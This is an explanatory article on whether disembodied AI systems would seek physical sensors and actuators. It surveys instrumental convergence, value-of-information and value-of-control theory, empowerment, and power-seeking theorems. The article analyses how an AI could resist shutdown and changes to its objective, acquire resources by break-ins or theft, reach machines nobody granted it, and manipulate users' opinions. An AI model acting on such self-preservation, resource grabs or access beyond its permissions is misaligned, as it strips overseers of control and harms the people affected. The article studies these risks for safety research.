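# Disembodied AI and the Acquisition of Physical Sensors and Actuators

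## What is the difference between an embodied and a disembodied AI system?

An embodied AI system has a body, such as a robot arm with a camera or a vehicle that drives itself. A disembodied system, such as a chatbot, takes in data and puts out text, code or commands without having a body. A long-running argument in AI safety is about what a disembodied system would do if it pursued an aim that depended on the physical world, and in particular whether it would acquire the means to sense that world and act in it. The argument goes back to two papers, from 2008 and 2012. It is hard to assess without first defining some terms, because researchers disagree on what "embodied" means.

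### The parts of a thermostat

A household thermostat has most of the relevant parts. Its thermometer is a *sensor*, which is any channel through which a system receives information about the state of the world. The switch that fires the boiler is an *actuator*, which is any channel through which a system's output changes the state of the world. An electrician wired both to the controller, and each of those connections is an *interface*, which gives the system the use of a sensor, an actuator or both. The thermostat's *objective* is whatever its choices aim to bring about, here a room at 20 degrees. An objective can differ from what the designers intended. If the thermometer hangs right above the radiator, the thermostat will keep the thermometer at 20 degrees while the rest of the room stays colder.

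The thermostat even qualifies as an *agent*. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani, et al., 2025) defines an agent as any entity that registers an observation through sensors, selects an action using a policy (a rule that maps observations to actions), and carries out that action through actuators. This definition requires neither consciousness nor learning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) illustrates the point about learning with a thermostat, which responds to every change in temperature by a rule that may never change.

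Sensors and actuators don't have to be hardware, either. Suppose someone removes a thermostat's thermometer and switch and keeps only the controller, as a program on a laptop. The tenant types "16 degrees", the program prints "turn the boiler on", and the tenant turns it on. The tenant is now both the sensor and the actuator, and the room still warms up as long as the tenant follows the program's instructions.

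A room temperature of 20 degrees is also a *physical objective*, which means that whether it is met depends on the state of the physical world outside the system's own output. The program cannot warm the room just by printing something on the screen.

The laptop program has no body in the ordinary sense, but it runs on a chip that draws power, and it stops if the battery dies. It is not, however, tied to one particular machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) observed in *The Superintelligent Will* that software agents can switch bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves, so the survival of any one physical object may matter little to their goals. "Disembodied" therefore describes a system's interfaces, not what it is made of. Every disembodied system needs hardware and energy from the moment it starts running, even if its objective is pure calculation.

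### Three definitions of embodiment

*Making High-Level AI Design Decisions Explicit Using a "Binary Stream" System-Designation Approach* (Mossbridge, 2024) describes ten either-or choices that AI designers tend to make without noticing, including whether a system is embodied. An embodied system has continuous access to information about its own hardware and software, such as battery charge, processor load and success rates. It may also be able to act, but sensing is enough; Mossbridge compares a system that can sense but not move to a paralyzed human. Mossbridge's example of a disembodied system is a song shuffler on a music service, which has no continuous access to its own status and gets information about the outside world only from what the listener does. Mossbridge also classifies most large language models (the text-trained programs behind chatbots) as disembodied. Yet a language model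 given continuous data on its own processor load would seem to count as embodied, even though it would gain no new ability to sense or affect anything outside its server.

Engineers who work on robot communications define embodiment differently. *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (Dai, Xiang and Yang, 2026) requires an embodied agent to have a real physical carrier, such as an industrial arm or an unmanned vehicle. It excludes simulated bodies and machines that only repeat a fixed program, which rules out old-fashioned factory arms and presumably thermostats. Chatbots are disembodied under this definition, though the paper says that disembodied agents can still reach the physical world through intermediaries.

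Christov-Moore and colleagues consider an agent embodied when its sensors, policy and actuators are themselves part of the environment's state, so that events in the environment can change how the agent sees, decides or moves. This makes embodiment a matter of degree. Even ordinary simulated learning agents have a little of it, because the states that affect reward alter their policies. A simulated creature that must find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp has more, and living organisms have the most, because the world can damage or rearrange them in almost any way. By the same reasoning, a chatbot in a data center has some embodiment, since a power cut stops its policy from running.

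These definitions serve different purposes. But if the question is whether a system would *acquire* sensors and actuators, a definition that awards embodiment for a processor gauge or a power cable gives away the answer at the start. From here on, an *embodied system* is one with dedicated physical sensors and actuators under its direct control, such as a robot. A *disembodied system* has no such sensors or actuators of its own, though it runs on physical hardware and may affect the world indirectly. This is close to the usage of Dai and colleagues, minus their demand that the machine adapt. The wired thermostat is embodied, in a very small way, and the laptop version is not. A program that watches security cameras and cannot move anything falls in between, and there it is more useful to say what the program can sense and do than to argue about the label. (Whether intelligence itself needs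 a body is a separate dispute.)

### From text to robots

Many arrangements fall between the laptop and a robot. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI system needs some channel of influence to have any external effect, and that the channel can be a software tool, a communication interface, an organization's workflow or a person who acts on the output. The arrangements below are ordered from the least direct control over physical things to the most direct, with the cold room as the example throughout.

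1. A person reads the system's text and decides what to do about it. The tenant sees "turn the boiler on" and may or may not get up.
2. The system uses software tools. It fetches tomorrow's forecast, compares energy tariffs and emails the landlord about the drafty window.
3. The system pays or persuades people to do things it has chosen. It books a plumber, settles the bill from an account and requests a photograph of the new valve.
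4. The system sends commands to programmable machines that somebody else owns and maintains. Here that means a boiler with an internet connection; in other settings it could be a 3D printer or a laboratory instrument.
5. The system runs a robot, with cameras and a gripper under its direct control, and the robot walks over and turns the valve.

People appear at two points on this scale, depending on whose plan they are carrying out. The tenant who reads a suggestion still decides what happens in the flat, while the plumber does a job the system specified and may not know that software placed the order.

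The scale ranks effects by how direct they are, not by their size, and one sentence of advice to the right person can change more than a warehouse robot does in a year. A system can also have one capability on the list without having those below it. A model that can describe in perfect detail how to turn a valve still cannot turn one, a point Sienicki and Sienicki stress in general terms. The details of an interface matter a great deal, since read-only access to a database is a sensor and permission to write to it adds an actuator. Two copies of one model can therefore differ enormously in what they can do if one runs in an isolated test environment and the other has tools and users.

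### Instrumental convergence

The main theoretical reason to expect a system to extend its own interfaces is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that many different final objectives give an agent reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. An *instrumental goal* is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve something else.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The published version opens with a chess-playing robot that looks harmless (Omohundro, 2008).

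Omohundro later gave his fullest account of the chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The paper supposes that the robot's utility function, the numerical score it assigns to outcomes, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players and nothing else. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so a future in which it is unplugged scores very low, and the robot has reason to prevent that. It also has reason to resist anyone who tries to alter its utility function to reward checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. More computing power would help it run its algorithms, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has reason to get both. The utility function includes no penalty for breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his 2008 conference talk, reduces these resources to four: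 space, time, free energy and matter.

Omohundro wrote that systems will have reason to acquire information by trading, spying, breaking in or "through better sensors". He also described a limit. A rational system divides its resources so that adding a little more to any part would bring the same gain, and one of his examples is the share of hardware that goes to "sense organs". A new camera is therefore worth adding only if it brings more gain than putting the same resources into memory or processing.

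The chess robot would not need its body to obtain books, tutors, money or other people's computers, since a chess program with an internet connection and no arm could in principle obtain them all.

A real chess engine does nothing of the sort, because it chooses only among legal chess moves, and buying a book is not one. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a skeptical post from a project at Utrecht University, took Omohundro to be describing AIs "of the kind we already have", which makes his argument easy to dismiss. He partly invited that reading by telling his 2008 audience that the argument covered every system they had discussed at the conference. But he added the condition that the systems become sufficiently powerful, and he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions *in the world* most likely to accomplish its goal. An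 engine confined to the board does not fit that definition. Whether the argument applies to a given AI system depends mainly on whether that system fits it, and a chess engine is poor evidence about systems that already write emails and run code.

Bostrom named the thesis and stated it more carefully. He wrote that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, but they feel no inner urge to do it. The two lists of goals overlap heavily.

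| What the system would seek | Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| To go on operating | Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| To keep its objective | Protecting the utility function, and the measurement of utility, from tampering | Goal-content integrity |
| To decide better | Self-improvement, explicit goals, rational choice | Cognitive enhancement |
| To do more with what it has | Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection |
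| To have more | Acquisition of resources | Resource acquisition |

Neither list has an entry for sensors and actuators. In Bostrom's scheme, information belongs with cognitive enhancement, and technology and resources are valuable for what they contribute to physical construction. The case for acquiring sensors and actuators therefore has to be derived from these goals, and his qualifications apply to it too. Knowledge and technology take effort to acquire, and an agent may do better without them. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and a system that gets reliable reports from a person may likewise have little use for a sensor. Agents that can't acquire resources easily may find that trying isn't worth the effort. Bostrom also expected more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons, and wrote mainly about a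 hypothetical superintelligence whose reasoning far exceeds any human's, so the thesis yields weaker predictions about less intelligent systems. It also predicts which instrumental goals an agent will pursue, not the particular actions it will take, so it doesn't predict whether a system that needs a valve turned will use a robot or a plumber.

### Reason, ability and permission

Whether a disembodied system would end up with physical sensors and actuators depends on three things, each of which calls for different evidence. The first is whether the system has a reason to acquire them, which depends on its objective and how much they would help it achieve that objective. The second is whether it is able to acquire and use them, which could involve hiring a plumber, getting past a password or operating a robot arm reliably. The third is whether people connect it anyway for their own convenience,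 in which case it may need neither a reason nor much skill.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system may receive broad permissions even though it performs poorly on long tasks, and that a highly capable system may work under close supervision. Demonstrating that a model can control a robot does not establish whether it would ever try to get one. A proof that some ideal agent would want more control also leaves open whether any existing system resembles that agent.

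The last two terms describe how a system comes to have an interface. *Granted access* is an interface that people deliberately gave the system, as when the tenant links the laptop program to the boiler. *Sought access* is an interface that the system obtained, or tried to obtain, on its own initiative. The chess robot's break-ins are a dramatic example, but a plain request also counts. A program that prints "please connect a thermometer" without being instructed to has sought access, and if the tenant agrees, the access is also granted. Both kinds can occur in a single task. Someone may give a system permission to run code on one machine (granted access), and the system may use that code to reach a second machine that nobody mentioned (sought access).

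## Why would an objective about the physical world give a system a reason to want sensors and actuators?

Omohundro and Bostrom left sensors and actuators off their lists of what an AI system would seek, but ordinary decision theory gives a reason to want them. A simple example with one agent and one physical objective is enough to derive that reason. The agent takes the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Here, saying that the agent has a reason to want a thermometer means only that its expected utility would be higher with one than without one.

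### The greenhouse

Suppose a program's objective is for the plants in a greenhouse to be in good condition in the morning. Overnight, the greenhouse is either too hot or too cold, with equal probability. Opening the vents corrects the heat, and turning on the heater corrects the cold. The right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Doing nothing is worth 0.2, because a few plants survive anyway.

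| What the program has | What it can do | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No interface | Nothing | 0.2 |
| A thermometer only | Register the problem without correcting it | 0.2 |
| Controls only | Pick a correction blindly and be right half the time | 0.5 |
| A thermometer and controls | Make the right correction every time | 1 |

The thermometer alone adds nothing and the controls alone add 0.3, but together they add 0.8. The controls are therefore worth 0.8 to a program that already has a thermometer. Similarly, a system that takes in a lot of data about the world but can change very little of it has more to gain from an actuator than a system that takes in no data.

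The numbers are invented, and other numbers can make the effect stronger. If doing nothing were worth 0.6, a program with only the controls would not use them, because a blind guess would still be worth only 0.5. Neither interface would then add value alone, but the pair would still add 0.4. An agent that considered one acquisition at a time would see no reason to acquire either.

A person can serve as both sensor and actuator here, as the tenant did for the laptop thermostat. If a perfectly reliable grower texts the temperature to the program and then does whatever it replies, the expected value is 1. If the grower follows the instruction only 80 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing, the expected value is 0.84, and direct control of the vents and heater would add the remaining 0.16. The program therefore has a reason to want *some* way to sense and act, but how much it would gain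 from its own sensors and actuators depends on how good its existing arrangements are.

### Free information

The *value of information* is how much an agent's expected result improves when it can observe something before it chooses. A thermometer has a value of 0.5 for a greenhouse program with controls and 0 for one without. For an ideal agent, the value is never negative if the information is free.

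The usual reference for this result is a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", though others reached it earlier. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) credits L. J. Savage with a proof in 1954, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to a neglected argument that Hosiasson published in 1931. Frank Ramsey had also proved it, in a note published after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990).

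The proof is short. Suppose the agent has to choose an act *a*, and an observation will have one of several results *e*. Write U(a, e) for the expected utility of the act given that result. An agent that chooses without looking has to settle on a single act and accept its average:

maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · U(a, e)

An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result:

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ U(a, e)

An agent's best expected value if it looks before acting can't be lower than if it acts without looking, because it can ignore what it sees and do what it would have done anyway. It is higher if some possible observation would make a different act strictly better. In the greenhouse, either correction is worth 0.5 on average when the program chooses blindly, while the best correction for each reading is worth 1.

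The argument assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and updates by *conditionalization*, setting its new probability for anything to its old probability given what it has observed. (Graves extended the result to agents that learn from uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in bad light.) The observation must also use up no resources, including time, and must not disturb whatever the agent's success depends on. If the only way to read a thermometer is to open the greenhouse door on a freezing night, looking can do more harm than good. Without such qualifications the conclusion is "clearly false", according to *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*.

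The guarantee also holds only on average, as judged by the agent's own probabilities. A thermometer that is right nine times in ten will occasionally lead the program to open the vents in a frost. Pettigrew's (2024) book-length treatment of the theorem, *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, also covers other theories of rational choice.

Good compared having a sensor with having none. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell had already answered the broader question of when one sensor is at least as good as another for *every* objective. Suppose two thermometers report only "hot" or "cold", and whichever is true, one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. Reversing each reading of the better one with probability one quarter would make it right 70 percent of the time too, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The worse thermometer is therefore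 equivalent to the better one plus noise. Blackwell showed that whenever two sensors are related this way, every expected-utility maximizer does at least as well with the less noisy one, whatever its objective. He also proved the converse, that if every such agent does at least as well with one sensor, the other must be equivalent to a noisy copy of it. Having no sensor is the extreme case, equivalent to having a sensor whose readings are pure noise.

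In most pairs of sensors, neither is a noisy version of the other. Whether a thermometer or a humidity gauge is more useful, for example, depends on the objective. A system has a very general reason to prefer a sharper version of the same sensor, but its reason to want a camera rather than a microphone is always specific to the job.

### Control, and a diagram for both

The *value of control* is how much an agent's expected result improves when it can set a variable that it could not set before. Ross Shachter and David Heckerman described it in 2010 as "the most a decision maker should be willing to pay a hypothetical wizard" for optimal control of an uncertain variable. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) repeats this definition. In the greenhouse, the value of control is 0.3 for a program without a thermometer and 0.8 for a program with one.

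Free control of a variable can't lower an ideal agent's expected utility either, for much the same reason: the agent could leave the variable as it was. This isn't true if merely having the control changes how others behave. For example, a grower who used to check on the plants at midnight might stop once the program controls the heater.

Working out such values normally takes numbers that nobody has for real systems. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) showed how much one can conclude without numbers, from a diagram of what causes what. Their *causal influence diagram* has a node for the agent's decision, one or more nodes for its utility, and a node for every other variable. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another, except that an arrow into the decision means the agent observes that variable before choosing. In the greenhouse, arrows run from the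 temperature and the heater (which can also stand for the vents) to the plants, whose condition is the utility. If the program has controls, another arrow runs from its decision to the heater.

To test a variable for value of information, one draws an arrow from it to the decision and supposes that the agent knows its own decision and all its other observations. The variable can have value if and only if it could still carry information about some utility that the decision affects. Formally, the variable and the utility must not be "d-separated", so at least one path between them must remain unblocked by what is already known. The test applies only to variables that the decision does not influence. Without the arrow from the decision to the heater, the decision affects no utility, so no observation has value. This agrees with the table, where the thermometer alone added nothing. If the arrow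 is present but the program already reads the temperature perfectly, a second thermometer fails the test, because its reading adds no information about the plants beyond what the temperature provides.

To test a variable for value of control, one first deletes the arrows from any observations that fail the information test. The variable can then have positive value of control exactly when a chain of arrows leads from it to the utility. The heater passes, and so does the thermometer reading, which affects the decision, which affects the heater, which affects the plants. An agent can therefore gain by controlling its own sensors, because better readings lead to better decisions.

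For each test, a variable that fails can't have positive value under any choice of numbers, while one that passes has positive value under at least one choice. Passing doesn't show that the value is positive in the case at hand, let alone large. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives.

### From a benefit to an incentive

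A disembodied program would benefit from controlling many things it cannot influence, including the weather. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) objects that the 2019 analysis overstated the incentives that shape an agent's choices because it counted every variable with positive value of control, even those the agent could not influence. The 2021 paper therefore adds the *instrumental control incentive*, which requires that control of a variable be both useful and possible. A diagram allows this incentive for a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

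Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that recommends posts and gets its utility from clicks. The opinions users held before seeing any posts affect what they click on, so those opinions have value of control, but the recommendations come too late to change them. The recommendations can affect users' later opinions, which in turn affect their clicks. The program may therefore have an incentive to influence those later opinions, for example by showing posts that stir up strong emotions and make clicks easier to predict.

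The unconnected greenhouse program can't influence the heater, just as the recommender can't influence users' original opinions. The heater has value of control, but no arrow leads to it from the program's decision, so the program has no instrumental control incentive. Such an incentive can arise only if the diagram includes a way for the program to obtain the interface. Suppose the program can print a request to the grower, who may respond by wiring up the thermometer and the heater. The diagram then needs a new variable, "connected", with an arrow to it from the decision and another from it to the heater. The connection now lies on a path from the decision to the plants, so the program can have an instrumental control incentive to bring it about.

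Even a small chance of approval can give the system a reason to ask. With the table's values, asking raises the expected value from 0.2 to 0.28 if the grower grants the request only one time in ten, assuming that asking has no downside.

This use stretches the diagram a little, because the theorems cover a single decision and the program makes two: it asks for the interface and later uses it. Everitt and colleagues mention a standard way to handle this, which is to fix the later decision in advance (say, "once connected, make the correction the reading indicates") and analyze only the earlier one. They also concede that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams. Acquiring an actuator is such a change, so the diagram has to include the possible connection as a variable from the start.

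### Empowerment

The greenhouse numbers belong to one objective. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, wanted a measure of control that does not depend on any objective. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treated an agent's surroundings as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent's actions are the message at one end, and its own later sensor readings are what arrives at the other. *Empowerment* is the capacity of this channel, meaning the largest amount of information about the actions that could reach the sensors:

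empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is the sensor reading after the last of them, and I is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits the reading reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

Suppose the greenhouse program can set the vents to any of four positions, and each position reliably produces a different temperature. If its thermometer can distinguish all four temperatures, the program's empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the thermometer shows only "warm" or "cool", with two positions leading to each, empowerment falls to 1 bit. With no sensor, it is 0, even though the vents still move. *Empowerment — An Introduction* (2013) describes empowerment as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly" influence the world.

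Empowerment is therefore a different quantity from expected utility. The program with controls and no thermometer gained 0.3 from guessing, though its empowerment was zero. Empowerment can also be positive without any gain in expected utility. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent that lives in complete darkness and would lose its eyes if evolution favored empowerment and eyesight took resources to maintain. If the agent can make a flash that it can see, it keeps both its eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

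An agent can raise its empowerment by moving to a place where its actions have clearer effects, or by modifying its sensors and actuators. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) simulated the second possibility in *Keep Your Options Open*. They placed an agent on an endless grid with a signal source at the center. At each step it could stay put or move to one of the four neighboring cells. Its sensor had up to 20 detectors within a 21-by-21 square around it and reported only which detector picked up the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm started with random layouts, added and removed detectors, and kept the five layouts that scored best on empowerment over four moves, minus a small penalty per detector. The researchers ran the algorithm at least ten times, for 1,000 generations each, and repeated the search for agents at different distances from the source.

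Up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were compact blobs of detectors that roughly registered the agent's position relative to the source. From 12 cells on, the best were thin arcs that registered only its direction. Some arcs also appeared at shorter distances but scored lower there, and nobody had programmed the switch from blobs to arcs. When the researchers instead fixed the sensor and evolved the actuator (the set of jumps the agent could make), the best actuators varied widely.

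These runs show that a single measure of control can favor quite different sensors in different places. They are weak evidence that an agent would seek sensors, because the algorithm, not the agent, redesigned the sensors and it rewarded empowerment.

Another simulation in the 2008 paper comes closer to a choice by the agent itself. A pole was hinged on a cart, and a controller could push the cart left or right with a fixed force. At each step, the controller made the push that led to the highest empowerment over the following ten pushes, measured by their effect on the pole's angle. This kept the pole balanced, although nobody had given the controller that task. Once a pole leans too far, it will fall whatever the controller does, and then no push makes a difference that the sensor can detect.

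Having more options can also help a program with an ordinary objective. In 1980 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard wrote a program to play Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's pieces. The program's objective was to win, and it learned how much weight to give various features of a position. Hibbard then added a feature for the number of moves open to the program minus the number open to its opponent. The program learned that having more moves than its opponent helped it win, and it improved so much that nobody in his department could beat it.

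### Hibbard's argument

In the greenhouse, someone wrote out the value of each interface in advance. An agent in the real world has to estimate for itself what a camera would be worth before it has one, and Hibbard pointed out that the standard mathematical model of a rational agent has no way to do this.

In that model, the agent has a fixed set of possible actions and a fixed set of possible observations. It evaluates an action by considering what it might observe next, what it would do then, and what it might observe after that. A new camera would deliver observations outside these sets, and a new arm would make possible actions outside them, so the calculation can't include the value of either. Computing power poses a similar problem. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), Hibbard pointed out that an agent can't use its present computer to work out, in time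 to act, what it would conclude with a faster one.

Hibbard's solution was to have the agent learn from its own record. After each past action, the agent adds up the utility that followed, giving less weight to utility that came later. It treats these totals as further observations and learns a model that predicts them from its actions. Then it takes the action with the highest predicted total. The agent doesn't have to simulate its future self with a faster processor, as long as it has learned how such changes affect its results. Hibbard compares this to chess, where a researcher found an approximate relationship between how many moves ahead a program searches and how well it plays. People can use that relationship to predict how well an improved program will play before they build it.

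The 2014 paper makes the argument only for computing resources. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (first posted in November 2014), Hibbard (2015) extends it to sensors and actuators by letting the sets of possible observations and actions grow over time. He argues that an agent that includes its own limits in its calculations will choose actions that increase its resources for observing, acting and computing. It can add cameras, hands and voices, or make its existing ones more precise, though he expects larger gains from scientific discovery and invention.

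The formal part of the argument supports a narrower claim than the caption makes. It shows how an agent *could* value an interface it lacks, but that value has to come from experience. Hibbard's design includes a training stage in which the designers force improvements on the agent so that it can learn how they affect its utility, and it may choose for itself only afterwards. An agent that has never gained a sensor would need to learn how one affects its utility some other way, perhaps by reading about what cameras have done for people. The design is also not a working program. Hibbard notes that finding its best models exactly would take far more computing power than anyone could build, so any real version would have to approximate them.

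Like Bostrom, Hibbard disliked calling this behavior a "drive", and he also rejected the word "goal". The agent adds a camera only when doing so raises its expected utility, and a utility function can assign lower value to outcomes in which the agent spied on people to get its observations. In the same book, he proves that an agent would never choose to rewrite its own decision rule if it had enough computing power for all its calculations and interacted with its environment only through observations and actions, because it would gain nothing by doing so. His argument for self-extension applies to agents that fall short of this ideal and account for their limitations, as any physical agent would have to.

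### What the derivation assumes

All of these arguments assume an agent with a physical objective. The greenhouse program's score must depend on the plants themselves. If the program is scored on how plausible its printed advice sounds, the heater has no effect on its score. The objective must also last long enough for the new interface to be useful. A program whose objective covers only the next ten seconds gains nothing from a thermometer that arrives days later, and an agent whose objective might change before the thermometer arrives has less reason to prepare for it. Some objectives give an agent reason to avoid new interfaces.

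The agent's model of the world also has to include the sensor or actuator it lacks. Good's proof takes the possible observations as given, and the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues require someone to know the causal relationships already. If the greenhouse program doesn't represent the possibility of a thermometer, it can't act on the 0.5 that a thermometer would be worth to it. A mistaken model can also lead a program to seek control of something useless, such as a heater that broke last winter.

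Finally, the agent must have some available action that could lead to the interface. A chess engine that can only make chess moves has no such action. For the greenhouse program, writing a line of text that a grower reads may be enough.

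## How many objectives share that reason?

The greenhouse program's particular objective gives it a reason to acquire a heater. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of objectives, so testing it requires determining how many of them supply the same reason. Since 2016, researchers have tried to settle this with theorems, and several philosophers have disputed what the theorems show. Much of the dispute is about how to count objectives.

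### Taking resources from a region that doesn't matter

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents the earliest of these models. It describes when an agent would take resources from a part of the world that its objective ignores, but it does not count objectives. The model divides a universe into regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region and divides its resources among them. The resources assigned to a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and those actions may use up or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states, and it follows a feasible plan that gives the highest total.

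An agent is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region gives it the same utility. It may still act there to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action in one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns the resources it needs and yields new ones. Their example is building solar panels, which uses energy at first but later returns it.

They proved three theorems about such an agent:

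1. Suppose an optimal plan leaves enough resources idle to pay for a cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent. Then at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region, because doing so costs the agent nothing.
2. Suppose the new resources would also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them. Then *every* optimal plan takes resources from the region.
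3. The same holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

A toy model called the Bit Universe illustrates the second theorem. Each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent gets a point for each 1 in region A and nothing for region B. A starts as 0 0 0 and B as 0 1 1. If the agent leaves B alone, the best it can do is burn one cell of A and use the energy to turn another into a 1, for a score of 1. If it burns all of B, it can turn every cell of A into a 1 and score 3.

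The model can also represent interfaces. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel by assuming that the agent's actions in a distant region have no effect until it has obtained and spent certain resources. A heater that the greenhouse program can't yet control is like that distant region, and the connection is the resource. If the connection allows a better result than any plan without it, and getting it returns at least the resources it uses, every optimal plan includes getting it. This need not involve force, because the agent trades with others for as long as trading brings it more than taking would.

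The model leaves out most of what could make an interface unattractive. In the model, extra resources never do any harm, whereas a real connection needs maintenance and may draw attention. The agent also always finds the best plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit makes it more or less omniscient. The theorems give conditions under which an agent will take resources, but they don't establish how many objectives meet those conditions.

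### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to count these objectives in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used *Markov decision processes*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the training of AI systems by reward. A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and a set of actions, and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state and serves as the agent's objective. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so an agent with a higher γ is more patient. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state *s*.

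Turner and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the reward function. They defined the POWER of a state (their capitals) as the average optimal value from that state, with two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for the current state, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent's choices can no longer affect that reward. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER therefore measures how well an agent could do, on average, from a given state if its objective were drawn at random.

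Suppose the greenhouse program has one irreversible choice. If it stays unconnected, the greenhouse settles permanently at the outside temperature. If it acquires control of the heater, it can settle the greenhouse permanently at any of three higher temperatures. There are therefore four lasting outcomes, one without the interface and three with it. Suppose also that the rewards for all states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so no outcome is favored in advance.

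A very patient agent cares almost entirely about the greenhouse's final state, so it acquires the heater whenever one of the three new outcomes has the highest reward of the four. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so acquiring the heater is optimal for three quarters of reward functions.

If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the expected reward without the heater is 1/2, and the expected best of the three outcomes with the heater is 3/4. These are also the POWER values of the unconnected and connected states. (The two appearances of 3/4 are a coincidence of the uniform distribution. The three-quarters share holds for any continuous distribution, while the expected reward depends on which one it is.) Other numbers of outcomes work the same way:

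| Lasting outcomes without the interface | Lasting outcomes with it | Share of reward functions that favor acquiring it | Expected best reward without it | Expected best reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 9 | 9/10 | 1/2 | 9/10 |
| 9 | 3 | 1/4 | 9/10 | 3/4 |

Turner and colleagues' proof relies on symmetry, so it does not need to assume independent rewards. If a reward function makes staying unconnected the best choice, swapping the reward for the unheated greenhouse with the reward for one of the three heated ones makes acquiring the heater best. Every reward function that favors staying therefore has a partner that favors the heater, so staying can never be the best choice in a majority of the arrangements of the same rewards. With four different rewards there are 24 arrangements, and 18 of them favor the heater.

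In the paper, "most" reward functions favor the larger of two sets of options if, among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. The theorem requires that relabeling some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single lasting outcome, so most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favor steering away from the ghosts, even though few resemble the game's score.

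### What the count implies about interfaces

The proof shows that the choice leading to more lasting outcomes is better under most reward functions, and it doesn't refer to bodies. If a robot arm would make three such outcomes possible and an email account thirty, the email account is better under most reward functions. If a reliable grower with a telephone can bring about everything the arm could, the arm adds no outcomes.

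The count also doesn't apply to sensors. An agent in a Markov decision process always knows which state it is in, so a thermometer would be useless to it. To include sensors, the model needs some uncertainty, as in the decision trees in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), where chance events and choices alternate. A thermometer gives the greenhouse program a sure result instead of a guess, and the program would gain exactly as much from that if its objective were dead plants as if it were healthy ones.

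In the example, acquiring the heater carried no penalty. If acquiring it subtracts an amount *c* from the program's reward, on the same scale as the uniform rewards, the share of reward functions that favor it drops from 3/4 to 3/4 − c + c⁴/4. A penalty of 0.25 reduces the share to about half. If the program has to ask for the heater and gets it only one time in ten, a penalty of 0.025 for asking has the same effect. A low chance of success alone doesn't change the share, provided that a refusal leaves the program where it was, but it makes the share very sensitive to small penalties.

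The result is also weaker when the agent is impatient. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state, and "connected" is as likely as "unconnected" to have the higher reward, so the share is one half.

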